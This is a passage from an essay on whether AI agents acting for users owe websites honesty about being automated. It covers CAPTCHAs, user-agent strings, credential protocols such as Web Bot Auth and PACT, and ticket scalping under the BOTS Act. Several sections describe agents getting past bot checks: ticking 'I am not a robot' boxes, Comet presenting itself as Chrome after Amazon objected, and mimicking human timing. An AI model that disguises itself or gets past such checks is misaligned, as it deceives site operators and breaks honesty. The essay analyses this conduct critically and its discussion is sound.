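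But an agent that says only "I am automated" gives a site little useful information. Srinivasan points out that anyone can put any name in a request, and a dishonest operator will use a false one. To hold someone accountable, the site needs to know who is behind a visit, and the operator could often identify that person afterwards from its records. The diner has already given the restaurant a name and telephone number, about as much information as restaurants have ever had.

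### Whom the truth is owed to

The remaining reason a site is owed an honest answer is the ordinary duty not to deceive people, which doesn't depend on ownership or published terms. This duty forbids false answers and disguises, but it rarely requires anyone to volunteer information, just as a stranger who walks past without introducing themselves hasn't deceived anyone.

Philosophers have long disputed whether the duty to be honest extends to everyone. In *Des réactions politiques* (1797), the French writer Benjamin Constant discussed a murderer who asks whether your friend, whom he is hunting, is hiding in your house. Constant argued that we have a duty to tell the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Immanuel Kant replied the same year in *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*. He argued that when people cannot avoid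 making a statement, they owe truthfulness to everyone, whatever the consequences, because a lie damages the trust in people's statements that all contracts depend on.

In the diner's case, Kant would certainly want the agent to answer truthfully, and Constant presumably would too. Unlike the murderer, the restaurant only wants to know whether a program is taking its tables, and a true answer harms nobody else. At worst, the site refuses the agent and the diner has to book by hand. Kant was writing about someone who has to say yes or no, but the agent can leave without answering, which makes a false answer harder to excuse.

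Kant and Constant would disagree about the blind diner. If a site's check shuts blind people out for no good reason, Constant's principle suggests that the site has lost its right to the truth, while Kant would still forbid the false answer. Most people side with Constant about the murderer. The case for honesty requires only the common view that lying needs a serious justification and that saving a few minutes on a dinner reservation isn't one, rather than Kant's absolute ban on lying.

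Kant's worry about trust is more useful here than his strictness. He didn't mean it as a prediction, but it works as one for human checks. If every delegated agent ticks the box, sites can no longer use the tick to tell humans from agents, and humans lose an easy way to show they are human. Srinivasan expects sites that can't tell good agents from bad ones to respond with more paywalls and compulsory logins. Both would burden people who have never used an agent.

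### What the labs tell their models

Because the diner on the train never sees the box, the decision falls in practice to whoever trained the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, first published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, not only users. A more specific rule, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, covers only what Claude tells users. It says Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know".

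Anthropic's reason for caring about honesty applies to the box on a booking site, even though the specific rule strictly doesn't, because the site is not a user. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a passage saying that as AIs gain influence, people need to be able to trust what they are told, including what AIs say about themselves. That applies to restaurant owners as well as users. Anthropic also admits that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

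OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. One of its five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that ticks "I am not a robot" is not being truthful about what it is doing. But OpenAI calls another of the values, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation, and the diner intends to get a table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says the five values often conflict. He also reports a new note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The note is part of a discussion of how to follow instructions, so it may well cover only restrictions set by OpenAI, developers and users, not those set by a website.

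These documents show what two companies want from their models. Both lean towards a truthful answer at an "I'm not a robot" checkbox, but the passages quoted here don't require an agent to announce itself to every site it visits.

### Borrowed browser names

Amazon's charge of false identification concerns the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. Browsers have used one another's names in this line for about thirty years. In the mid-1990s some sites sent their better pages only to Netscape's browser, which identified itself as "Mozilla", so Microsoft put that name in Internet Explorer's string too. Later browsers added more names for the same reason. Chrome's string now includes Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari as well as Chrome. Rescorla notes that Vivaldi, a smaller browser built on the same code as Chrome, mostly just sends Chrome's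 string, and that Brave often does something similar.

Given that history, using another browser's name in a user-agent string is weak evidence of deception. Site owners know that these strings are full of other browsers' names, and Comet is built on Chrome's code. When Comet first appeared in Amazon's store, it identified itself as Chrome, as Vivaldi does.

The defence weakens after that. Vivaldi borrows Chrome's name because sites that treat the two browsers differently are usually making a mistake, as the underlying code is the same. A site that treats an agent differently from a person is responding to a real difference, whether or not its response is fair. Nor does an agent have to choose between working properly and naming itself. Amazon has an agent of its own, Amzn-User, which fetches live pages when, for example, a customer asks Alexa a question. Its string keeps the usual Mozilla,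 Chrome and Safari names and adds "Amzn-User" among them. (Amazon warns that this agent may not follow every instruction a site leaves for robots, since a user can set it off. So it seems to think that an agent acting for someone may sometimes disregard a site's wishes, provided it gives its name.)

Perplexity could have done the same. According to Ropes & Gray, it declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Wanting to avoid a block is understandable, since sites often turn away agents that identify themselves. But once Amazon had asked, Perplexity was using an old convention to hide something that Amazon had told it mattered.

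Part of the impression Comet gave was true, however. In a later paragraph of the complaint, which Rescorla also quotes, Amazon alleges that the agent's requests "falsely represented themselves as requests from authenticated, logged-in customers", but the customers had logged in and asked for the shopping. An agent that clicks the same buttons as everyone else is only using the site, whereas adding random pauses and typing errors has no purpose except to pass a program off as a person.

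### Silence, puzzles and the ticked box

Many sites score their visitors invisibly, without showing them a question. An agent that visits such a site, moves the cursor in its own way and says nothing about itself hasn't made a false statement or deceived anyone, though it may be breaking the owner's terms.

Ticking a box labelled "I am not a robot" is harder for an agent to defend, because the box asks the visitor to affirm a statement. That statement is about whoever is clicking, so the agent can't defend the tick by saying that "I" means the human customer it is acting for. That defence does work for a box saying "I am over 18", which is about the customer, so an assistant can truthfully tick it for an adult boss. OpenAI's agent seems to have taken the robot box to be about itself when it explained that it was clicking to prove it was not a bot.

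A false answer to a tickbox can be a lie even if only a server receives it. James Mahon's entry on lying and deception in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement, believed false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. Here the other person is the owner of the booking site, who chose the question and will act on the answer, even though software collects it. Likewise, a taxpayer who invents a deduction in an online return has lied to the tax office even if no official ever opens the file.

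It is less clear that an agent lies when it solves a picture puzzle, because people dispute whether solving one states anything. Picking out the traffic lights shows an ability, and someone who picks a lock hasn't claimed to own the house. If solving a puzzle states nothing, the agent hasn't lied, and the site has to object instead that the agent passed a barrier without permission. Even Kant's rule would then let the blind diner's agent solve a puzzle, though not tick the box. There is less room for doubt on Amazon's site, because Amazon has announced that it counts completing a CAPTCHA as concealment.

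An agent can also stop at the checkbox and send it to the diner's phone. The diner ticks it, truthfully, and the agent goes on to book the table. The site's operator may still wrongly believe that the diner is doing most of the clicking. But the tick is true if it means only that a person is there. It would be false if it also meant that a person will do the rest, but few visitors would read that much into five words. An operator who wants to know whether an agent is doing the rest can ask in plain language, as Amazon does.

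## The case for declared agents that can prove whom they act for

Suppose the booking site does ask in plain language, and the diner's agent truthfully answers that it is a program. The site still can't tell it from a reseller's bot, so it may well turn both away. In that case, the diner loses a table because the agent was honest. According to Agent Community, a website about AI agents, an agent has no channel for telling a site that it is authorized and acts for an identified user, so defences against abuse also stop errands that people deliberately handed over.

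People who hold the third position want to build that channel. They think an agent should say that it is automated, show that a real person authorized it, and then be treated much as that person would be. The site would get a true answer, and the diner would still count as an ordinary customer.

Cloudflare turned this into a rule, the Intermediation Principle, in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*. As quoted in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), the rule says that the relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". Sites should be able to serve a user who comes through an agent, and hold that user to account, as if the user had come directly. A restaurant shouldn't refuse a diner a table for booking through an agent, and should still be able to charge the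 diner for not turning up. The treatment isn't exactly the same, because Cloudflare wants the agent and its operator to be answerable too. Unlike a diner, an agent doesn't tire and can work in parallel.

### Why saying so is not enough

In a hypothetical example, 100 automated visits to a booking site include 20 from delegated agents on ordinary errands and 80 from abusive programs. If the site asks each visitor whether it acts for a real person, all 100 will say yes, because saying so takes no effort. The chance that a visitor who says yes is a delegated agent is 20%, the same as before the site asked.

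Now suppose that 90% of the delegated agents hold some credential, and that only 1% of the abusive programs manage to get one.

| | Delegated | Abusive | Chance that a visit is delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| With a credential | 18 | 0.8 | about 96% |
| Without a credential | 2 | 79.2 | about 2.5% |

In general, if a share $d$ of visits is delegated, and a share $c$ of delegated agents and a share $f$ of abusive programs hold the credential, then

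$$P(\text{delegated}\mid\text{credential}) = \frac{d\,c}{d\,c + (1-d)\,f}.$$

So credentials can work. If an abusive visit costs the site as much as an ordinary booking earns, credentials change the site's most profitable choice from blocking everyone to admitting the holders, and 18 diners get their tables.

But the two honest agents without a credential can end up worse off than before, even though their behavior hasn't changed. Suppose an abusive visit costs the site a tenth of what an ordinary booking earns. Before credentials existed, the site did best by letting all 100 visitors in. Once they exist, it does best by blocking everyone who lacks one, including these two agents, because that group contains about 40 abusive programs for each delegated agent.

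The credential is useful only to the extent that abusers find it hard to get. The 96% figure depends largely on only 1% of abusive programs having it. If 10% had it, the figure would fall to 69%, and if half did, it would fall to 31%.

### Signed requests

The user-agent string is easy to fake, and Cloudflare says agents often send Chrome's because they have no clear way to identify themselves as partly automated browsers. A site can also compare a request's network address with the operator's published list. That works until several companies share an address or the operator changes its addresses.

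Web Bot Auth is a protocol that replaces an agent's bare name with a cryptographic signature. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the keys are arranged.

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own web domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software signs chosen parts of the request with the private key. These normally include the address of the site and an expiry time, so that nobody can copy the signature and use it elsewhere or next week.
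3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature against the request.
4. If the two match, the request came from someone who holds the private key, and the site applies whatever policy it has for that operator.

A reseller can pass its software off as Chrome but can't forge a large operator's signature. However, the signature identifies only the company that sent the request. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category of "signed agents", which end users direct but the platform running them signs for. The signature therefore doesn't show a booking site whether there is a real diner behind the request.

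The site therefore has to judge each customer by how the operator's customers behave on average. When one of them misbehaves, the obvious response is to block the operator's platform, which Cloudflare concedes can shut out honest people who only want to order a pizza.

The makers of reCAPTCHA have the same complaint. In July 2025 a member of the team presented Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025) to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards. According to the slides, anti-abuse systems put a lot of effort into spotting automation, so agents are "guilty by association" because they are automated. The presenter also admitted in the slides that anti-abuse operators are currently in the way of users, agents and sites that all want the same thing.

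As a remedy, Google proposes that each operator separate its traffic by user, under pseudonyms. If customer 4821 of a certain operator tried to reserve forty tables, the booking site could then block that customer without blocking the operator's others. Google also wants reCAPTCHA to report bad interactions to the operator, so that the operator can deal with the customer. Operators have some reason to cooperate, because bad users hurt their reputation. The slides explicitly put real identity out of scope: "We don't need or want authoritative user identity."

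This is a modest request from a company that could have asked for much more, and it would meet most of a booking site's needs. But it depends on the operator, because a careless one that lets a banned customer quickly open a new account will also give them a new pseudonym.

### Hashed user IDs

Cloudflare's November paper lists 14 problems that agents cause for sites and proposes a four-level scale of user identity. While standards bodies work on something better, Cloudflare offers its customers a stopgap, the Hashed User ID, which lets them act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else on the same agent platform.

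Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that when someone logs in to a site Cloudflare protects, Cloudflare uses a cryptographic function to turn the username into a string of characters. It doesn't store the username itself. The same username on the same site always gives the same string, so the site can follow an account even when its network address changes. Cloudflare generates the string separately for each domain, so two sites can't match strings to identify a shared user.

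This ID is useful against someone who switches between addresses, but it identifies an account, not a person. Someone with fifty accounts has fifty IDs, and a diner who books as a guest has none. It also doesn't prove delegation, because nothing in it comes from the diner. An agent that logs in with a stolen password gets the victim's ID. Lee mentions that 41% of logins across Cloudflare's network used leaked credentials. That figure presumably includes many honest people who reuse old passwords, but it suggests that a successful login is weak evidence that the account's owner sent the agent.

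### Delegation credentials

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that lets a site verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that the user has allowed it to do particular things. The credential contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, some information about the user, and signatures that let the site check all of this. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "Log in with" buttons and app requests for permission to read your calendar.

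The diner might log in to an identity provider before boarding the train and authorize the agent to book one table for two, tonight, in the diner's name. The provider would sign a record of this permission, and the agent would present it to the booking site. The site would check the signature, check that the request falls within the permission, and confirm the table. If the agent then asked for three more tables, or for a $300 gift card, the site could refuse.

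The explicit limits are probably the most valuable part. A user can tell an agent not to overspend, but the site doesn't receive that instruction, and hidden instructions on a web page may override it. A spending limit in the credential still restricts a hijacked agent if the site enforces it. South and colleagues also want credentials to list what an agent is unable to do. In their example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary password. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a doctor can, but the agent can't process video, so it bases a diagnosis on the text alone. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a human to review the recording.

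The weak point is the delegation's link to the person. South and colleagues would accept anything from an email account to a more robust digital identity, but some of these are much easier for an abuser to get than others. Anybody can open a hundred email accounts and could use each one to issue a delegation that passes every check. A ticket reseller can also sign a genuine delegation.

### Tokens that name nobody

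A delegation credential tied to a robust identity makes the diner accountable because it identifies the diner to the site, or at least to the identity provider. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes this as part of a general tradeoff, in which a system for governing access can be any two of decentralized, anonymous and accountable, but not all three.

The web today is decentralized and anonymous, so a visitor whom a site blocks can return under a new identity. If everyone logged in with an existing account, the web would be decentralized and accountable, but people would have to identify themselves and let a third party see which sites they visit. Keeping visitors both anonymous and accountable probably requires someone to set and enforce rules, and Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that does both for the same party. The closest precedent it can find is the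 certificate system that lets browsers trust websites, which covers servers, not visitors.

"Pick two" is an unproven rule of thumb. Cloudflare calls decentralization mandatory and hopes to have the other two as well, though it admits it doesn't yet fully know how.

The most promising approach is a family of anonymous tokens that began with Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol that let people using the Tor anonymity network skip some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. An issuer checks something about a visitor, such as whether they solved a puzzle, and gives them tokens. The visitor later presents a token to another site, which can verify that it is genuine but can't link it to the visit in which it was issued.

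This sounds impossible, but the trick is fairly simple. In the version that uses RSA, a standard signature scheme, the issuer has public numbers $n$ and $e$ and a secret number $d$, and signs a value by raising it to the power $d$. The visitor's browser chooses a token value $t$, disguises it by multiplying it by $r^{e}$ for some random $r$, and sends the result to be signed. The issuer returns

$$\left(t\,r^{e}\right)^{d} \equiv t^{d}\,r \pmod n.$$

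The browser divides by $r$ to get $t^{d}$, a valid signature on $t$. The issuer saw only the disguised number, so it can't recognize $t$ when the visitor uses it.

Privacy Pass handles misbehaviour badly. If an issuer gives someone 100 tokens and they turn abusive after using two, nobody can withdraw the other 98 without cancelling everyone's tokens or risking people's privacy. Newer designs therefore put a hidden counter inside the credential. A site can check that the counter is above a threshold, and can raise or lower it after each visit, without seeing its value.

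Mozilla (2026) describes a design built on these parts, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). It began sketching the design with Cloudflare, Chrome and others at a W3C workshop in May 2026. PACT is based on the premise that bots do harm by operating beyond human scale, so a site only needs to know that each visitor is subject to a limit. An attacker who can create new identities at will could get around such a limit, so the design ties it to something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing.

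Suppose the diner pays for a VPN, a service that hides the user's network address. Because the diner is a paying customer, the VPN company issues a few endorsement tokens to the diner's browser. At the booking site, the browser exchanges one token for a credential with a counter inside. The site can confirm that the endorsement came from one of the companies it trusts, but can't tell which one. If the diner behaves well, the site can raise the counter. If the browser starts asking for cancellations every ten seconds, the site can lower the counter until the credential stops working.

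Mozilla accommodates agents in either of two ways. An agent can carry its user's credential, which keeps the user accountable and gives the agent no more access than the user would have. Or the operator can issue endorsements for its agents, much as the VPN company does for its customers, and sites can decide whether to accept them.

If a site can't see who endorsed a newcomer, it can't tell a strong endorsement from a weak one, so it has to give every newcomer the same access. Mozilla says that in practice the weakest source will determine that level of access. In the invented example, the share of abusive programs that get in depends on whichever trusted company is easiest to fool.

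An agent also doesn't declare itself by presenting its user's credential. The site learns only that the visitor is within its limit, so it could admit the diner's agent without knowing that it is an agent. People who think a delegated agent should count as its user would accept this, but those who think the site is owed a true answer about automation would want the agent to say what it is as well as present its token, which the mathematics allows.

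### One person, one credential

None of these credentials necessarily shows how many people are behind a group of agents. One person can hold several subscriptions and phone numbers, and could use them to back several agents. A personhood credential is meant to solve this problem. Its issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who hasn't already enrolled, then gives them a credential that lets them show this without revealing their name.

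South and colleagues suggest combining this with delegation. An online space meant only for people could admit an agent that shows a link to a verified person who can't take part directly or prefers not to. World, a company that scans people's irises so that each person can enrol only once, applies the idea to agents in a product called AgentKit.

If each agent had to carry a credential tied to one person, a booking site could enforce a limit of two reservations per person per evening. A reseller who wanted 50 tables would then need 25 people. The reseller could still pay 25 people to lend their credentials, and an iris scan is a lot to require for a dinner reservation.

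### Who decides which agents count

A common worry is that a few companies will end up deciding who may send an agent. Agent Community calls Web Bot Auth the right building block for accountable machine traffic, but objects that Cloudflare's programme for getting signed agents widely trusted is "centralized and curated". Operators must apply to Cloudflare and meet its policy. This gives one firm a good deal of power, because Cloudflare handles traffic for a large share of the web and also sells the tools that block other agents.

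Mozilla's history of earlier attempts supports the worry that requiring proof could shut people out. Google's Web Environment Integrity, abandoned in 2023, would have used a visitor's device to verify its browser and operating system, and sites could have blocked any browser they hadn't approved. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, protect privacy fairly well, but only people with approved hardware can get them.

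Defenders reply that the protocol is open. Any operator can publish a key, and each site can decide which keys to trust. Cloudflare proposes that under any future system, anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still reach the web. This is a good test, but a restaurant owner won't evaluate two hundred operators' keys. The owner will accept the default setting of whichever security company protects the site, so the protocol's openness may matter less than who sets the default. Mozilla sees a similar problem in PACT, where cautious sites might trust only a few well-known endorsers. It proposes privately pooling statistics on how much abuse comes through each endorser, so that a site could judge an unfamiliar one on its record.

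Some useful programs have no individual user. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, writes for the EFF that automated access to public information is a central benefit of a free and open internet, and that tools for finding, preserving and analysing information depend on it. An archive's crawler could sign its requests, but it could never show that it was acting for a particular person. If sites came to expect that proof, programs like this would fare as badly as the two unlucky agents in the invented example.

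### What the site learns about the user

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, is more concerned about the privacy of the people behind the agents. A credential that specifies more precisely what an agent may do also reveals more about what its user is trying to do. Someone might use an agent because of a disability, or to look for work without their current clients finding out. An ordinary browsing history shows that a person visited several airlines, but a detailed delegation could show that they wanted a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about.

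Sites rarely need all this information, which partly answers the objection. The booking site, for example, doesn't need to know where else the agent went that day. Flanagan points out that an agent can show it has authority for an action without revealing who granted it. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate parts of life, so that an agent doesn't bring information from work to a personal errand. An anonymous token reveals even less.

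The mathematics protects only the token, though, and Cloudflare notes that sites may still link visits through network addresses, cookies, accounts or timing. Cloudflare also makes the strongest point against its own project, which is that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." A system built to show that a visitor solved a puzzle could just as easily show that they own a recent phone or have a Google account, and sites could then require that proof.

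Cloudflare answers that sites are restricting access anyway, by demanding logins and blocking VPNs, and that an explicit request for proof is better than covert fingerprinting because the user can see it and refuse. That seems right, but users can really refuse only if the site offers another way in. Mozilla's design keeps one, since a visitor without endorsements could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account.

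### Agents that run on the user's own computer

Web Bot Auth suits cloud agents best, because the operator's servers send the requests and can sign them. A local agent sends its requests from the diner's laptop. Its maker could build a signing key into every copy of the software, but anyone who installed a copy could try to extract the key and use it to sign a reseller's traffic. The diner could publish a personal key on their own domain, but the booking site would have no reason to trust an unfamiliar domain.

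The main proposals mostly postpone the problem. Google's slides list browser-based and self-hosted agents as future nice-to-haves. Cloudflare's November paper limits its main argument to agents hosted away from the user's device and discusses local agents separately. The main argument therefore doesn't cover Comet's assistant, the subject of the best-known dispute in this area.

A credential that belongs to the user rather than the operator would avoid this problem. A PACT credential is stored in the user's browser, where a local agent can present it, and South and colleagues intend delegation credentials to work wherever the agent runs. Without such a credential, a local agent could still name itself, as Amazon asks, but that would not prove anything.

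### Sites may still refuse

A site can check every signature, confirm that a real diner sent the agent, and still turn it away. Sites do refuse agents that declare themselves, and a credential gives a site information but no reason to let the agent in.

Sites sometimes refuse agents because of advertising, which no credential can address. A control Cloudflare released with its November paper lets customers block some agents only on pages that carry ads. This seems slightly at odds with a principle about upholding the relationship between users and sites, though Cloudflare might say that seeing ads is part of that relationship.

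The best reply is that credentials remove one excuse for blocking agents. A site that blocks them today can say, often truthfully, that it can't tell diners from resellers. If it could tell them apart and still refused the diner's agent, it would be making a commercial decision that customers could hold against it. In a competitive market, some restaurants would want the bookings. This doesn't help someone who needs a site with no competitor, such as a government office's appointment site.

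Like defenders of the delegated-human argument, defenders of this position therefore need a moral premise as well as a protocol. The premise is that a site that knows it is dealing with a customer's agent should treat the agent much as it would treat the customer, unless it has a reason based on how agents behave differently. This would allow a limit on the number of requests.

### How much of this exists

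Cloudflare said in April 2026 that it, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business had started signing requests from their platforms. According to Lohe and Allen in *Securing agentic commerce*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay help merchants recognize approved shopping agents, and both use Web Bot Auth to authenticate them.

Over one month, one security firm saw more requests from Meta's agent, Muse, than from all other agents combined (Southern, 2026, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*). Meta began signing some of Muse's requests only around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this finding to the bot-detection company DataDome and reports that few requests carried a signature. Southern also reports that most of the agent requests went to product and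 search pages, not checkouts. Many of those visits probably involve no login, so there would be no user ID to hash for a Hashed User ID.

The standard is late. The IETF working group started in October 2025 and planned to submit its authentication method by 30 April 2026, according to its page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. The protocol draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is dated 26 June. For its July meeting, the group scheduled 40 minutes on that draft and another 40 on *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), which proposes a way to tell wanted traffic from unwanted without tying a request to a particular sender (IETF, 2026). (Rescorla is the engineer who defended Comet's assistant against Amazon.) The group was still at work in October, according to *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026).

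Proof that an agent acts for a real person is further off. Privacy Pass handles billions of tokens a day at Cloudflare, but mostly for privacy relay services. PACT is still a design, and Mozilla says many details remain open and the whole system needs rigorous security analysis. A PACT endorsement may rest on only a subscription, so The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* overstates what the tokens show when it describes them as proof that a real person is behind a session. Verifiable delegation has reached the IETF only as a set of proposals, according to Tech Policy Press. Cloudflare's coalition on the subject had not named its members when it launched in November.

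For now, then, the diner's agent could at most show which company runs it. Because so few agents can prove whom they act for, the lack of a credential is only weak evidence against a visitor. If 10% of the delegated agents in the invented example held one, the chance that a visitor without one was a delegated agent would fall only from 20% to 18.5%. As more agents get credentials, honest agents without one will come under more suspicion.

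## Scalping and spam: does a real person behind each agent prevent the harm?

The delegated-human argument relies on the assumption that an agent doing one authorized person's ordinary task causes no spam, scalping, scraping or account fraud. Credentials may one day prove that the authorized person exists, but that wouldn't show whether the task is harmful. Scalping and spam are hard to square with the assumption because they do harm through volume and speed, so a thousand tasks that each look harmless can together amount to scalping or spam.

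Cloudflare wrote in April 2026 that there is "no meaningful difference" between an AI assistant booking concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them by hand. In context, this is a claim about traffic, and as such it seems right. Both come from many places, make few requests each and want to stay anonymous, and the site wants to make things easy for anyone using it as intended. But the same post opens with a tech enthusiast who automates the booking of concert tickets for the moment sales open at night, and who presumably expects to do better that way than by hand.

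### A thousand tickets, ten thousand fans

In a hypothetical sale, a venue offers 1,000 tickets, one per person, first come, first served. Ten thousand fans start buying the moment the sale opens. Two thousand use agents that complete the purchase in 5 seconds, and the other 8,000 buy by hand, which takes 60 seconds.

The agents take every ticket with 55 seconds to spare. Half of the fans using agents get one, and the fans without agents get none. Yet nobody resells a ticket or exceeds the limit. Each agent acts for one accountable fan, on one ordinary task, at a volume the fan could have managed by hand, so the sale meets every condition of the narrow version of the argument.

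Now the venue switches to a lottery that takes entries for a day, accepts one per verified person, and draws 1,000 names. An agent that enters in 5 seconds has the same chance as a person who enters later that day.

| | Tickets to the 2,000 agent users | Tickets to the 8,000 others | Tickets per agent user | Tickets per other fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
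| Lottery, one entry per verified person | 200 | 800 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lottery, each agent enters ten times | about 714 | about 286 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The last row shows the average result if the venue runs a lottery without verifying anyone and each agent enters under ten email addresses. Agent users then hold 20,000 of the 28,000 entries. So the lottery needs either the credential described earlier, which shows that each entrant is a unique person, or something cruder, such as a name on the ticket and a check at the door.

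Cloudflare's claim is therefore true when the site runs a proper lottery or has enough for everyone, as when an agent books a table at a half-empty restaurant. It is false when more people want something than can have it and the site gives it to whoever is fastest.

First-come sales were never fair, as defenders of delegated agents can point out, because they favour people with good internet connections and free mornings. But human speeds overlap. Someone who usually takes 65 seconds will sometimes beat someone who usually takes 55, so most fans had some chance. Fans buying by hand have no chance against agents that are twelve times faster.

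A better reply is that 1,000 real fans still see the show at face value, and the agents only change which fans get tickets. This is much less harmful than resale, where fans may pay double. But every ticket an agent user gains is one that another fan loses, and the advantage doesn't last. If the other 8,000 fans get agents too, everyone is back to one chance in ten, and the venue's servers have to handle all 10,000 attempts in 5 seconds. Fans whose agents take only 3 seconds would then have the advantage.

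Disclosure wouldn't fix this by itself, because a declared agent is just as fast. An ordinary limit on traffic wouldn't fix it either. Cloudflare gives the example of a cap of ten requests a second for each client, which an agent buying one ticket in 5 seconds might never reach. The venue could make declared agents wait 55 seconds, but that would give agents a good reason not to declare themselves.

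The narrow argument therefore also requires that, where goods go to the fastest buyer, the agent be no faster than its user would have been. An operator could build in a delay. On Amazon's site, though, an agent that slowed itself down without identifying itself as an agent might break the rule against hiding by copying human speed, so it would have to disclose what it was too.

### What the BOTS Act forbids

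The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, appears in the US Code as *Unfair and deceptive acts and practices relating to circumvention of ticket access*. It forbids anyone to "circumvent a security measure, access control system, or other technological control or measure" protecting a website if the ticket issuer uses that control to hold buyers to its published ticket limits or to protect its published rules about the order in which people buy. It also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if the seller took part or should have known.

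The first prohibition doesn't mention resale, so buying for yourself is no defence. The Act has only two exceptions, one for investigating or litigating violations and one for security research. A fan whose agent gets past a CAPTCHA to buy two tickets could in principle break the Act.

It's less clear whether the fan actually does. A CAPTCHA at the front of a ticket queue plausibly protects the order of the queue, but the Act doesn't define "circumvent", and an agent that solves the puzzle as its user would have done hasn't obviously circumvented it. The parties in *Ticketmaster v. RMG* disputed the same word under copyright law. The Act also covers only events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't apply to the diner.

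The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used the Act rarely and against businesses. When it sued a broker called Key Investment Group in August 2025, the National Consumers League counted the case as only the second enforcement of the Act in nearly a decade. Cases have been more frequent since. In September 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for deceptive pricing tactics*, the agency and seven states sued the largest ticket seller and its parent company, partly under the Act. In July 2026, the FTC sued another broker, Elite Events.

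Key Investment Group asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it used no bots and that the Act covers only those who do. The US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) rejected this in April. The Act applies to "any person", and the court reasoned that people working together could cause the same harm as bots. (Live Nation soon argued that the ruling helped its own bid for dismissal, as Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid* (2026) reports.)

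The allegations have not yet been proven, but they show how little a site can learn from one account at a time. According to the FTC, the broker used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six. That averages 5.6 tickets per account, so most of the accounts could have seemed to belong to fans buying for their families.

The case against Elite Events bears more directly on delegated agents, because some of the accounts were in real people's names. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the company recruited buyers known as "pullers" and used accounts in their names as well as invented ones. In November 2024 one of the owners emailed more than fifty employees and agents about a Tate McRae concert, telling them to "buy all we can" and to use a new account, card number and email address if they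 had already bought tickets to it.

A puller, who buys tickets for someone else to resell, could open an account in their own name and send an agent with a genuine delegation credential to buy six tickets. The purchase is scalping because the tickets are meant for resale, but the site can't see that when the order arrives. Tickets that only the named buyer can use would deal with this better than any check on who is clicking.

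A solving service charges a third of a cent per CAPTCHA, which wouldn't deter such a business either. The FTC alleges that Elite Events bought 86,869 tickets to events where it exceeded the limit and made over $3.5 million in profit from reselling them, or about $40 a ticket. The company could have paid every puller a few dollars a ticket for the use of their name and still kept most of that profit.

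The FTC settled the case for a penalty of $10.7 million but suspended all except $300,000, less than a tenth of the alleged profit, because the defendants couldn't pay. The proposed order also forbids the two owners to use multiple accounts to get around limits or to pay for tickets with a card in anyone else's name. These rules tie the owners' purchases to their own identities, as a lottery with verified entrants would do for everybody.

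### Driving tests in Britain

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests in England, Scotland and Wales, also gives scarce appointments to whoever is quickest. It releases a week of appointments at 6am every Monday, 24 weeks ahead. Earlier slots appear when somebody cancels or an examiner becomes free. According to DVSA's *Driving test appointments*, most test centres have no waiting list and the agency can't notify anyone when a slot opens. Learners who want an earlier test have to keep checking, though DVSA warns them not to check too often.

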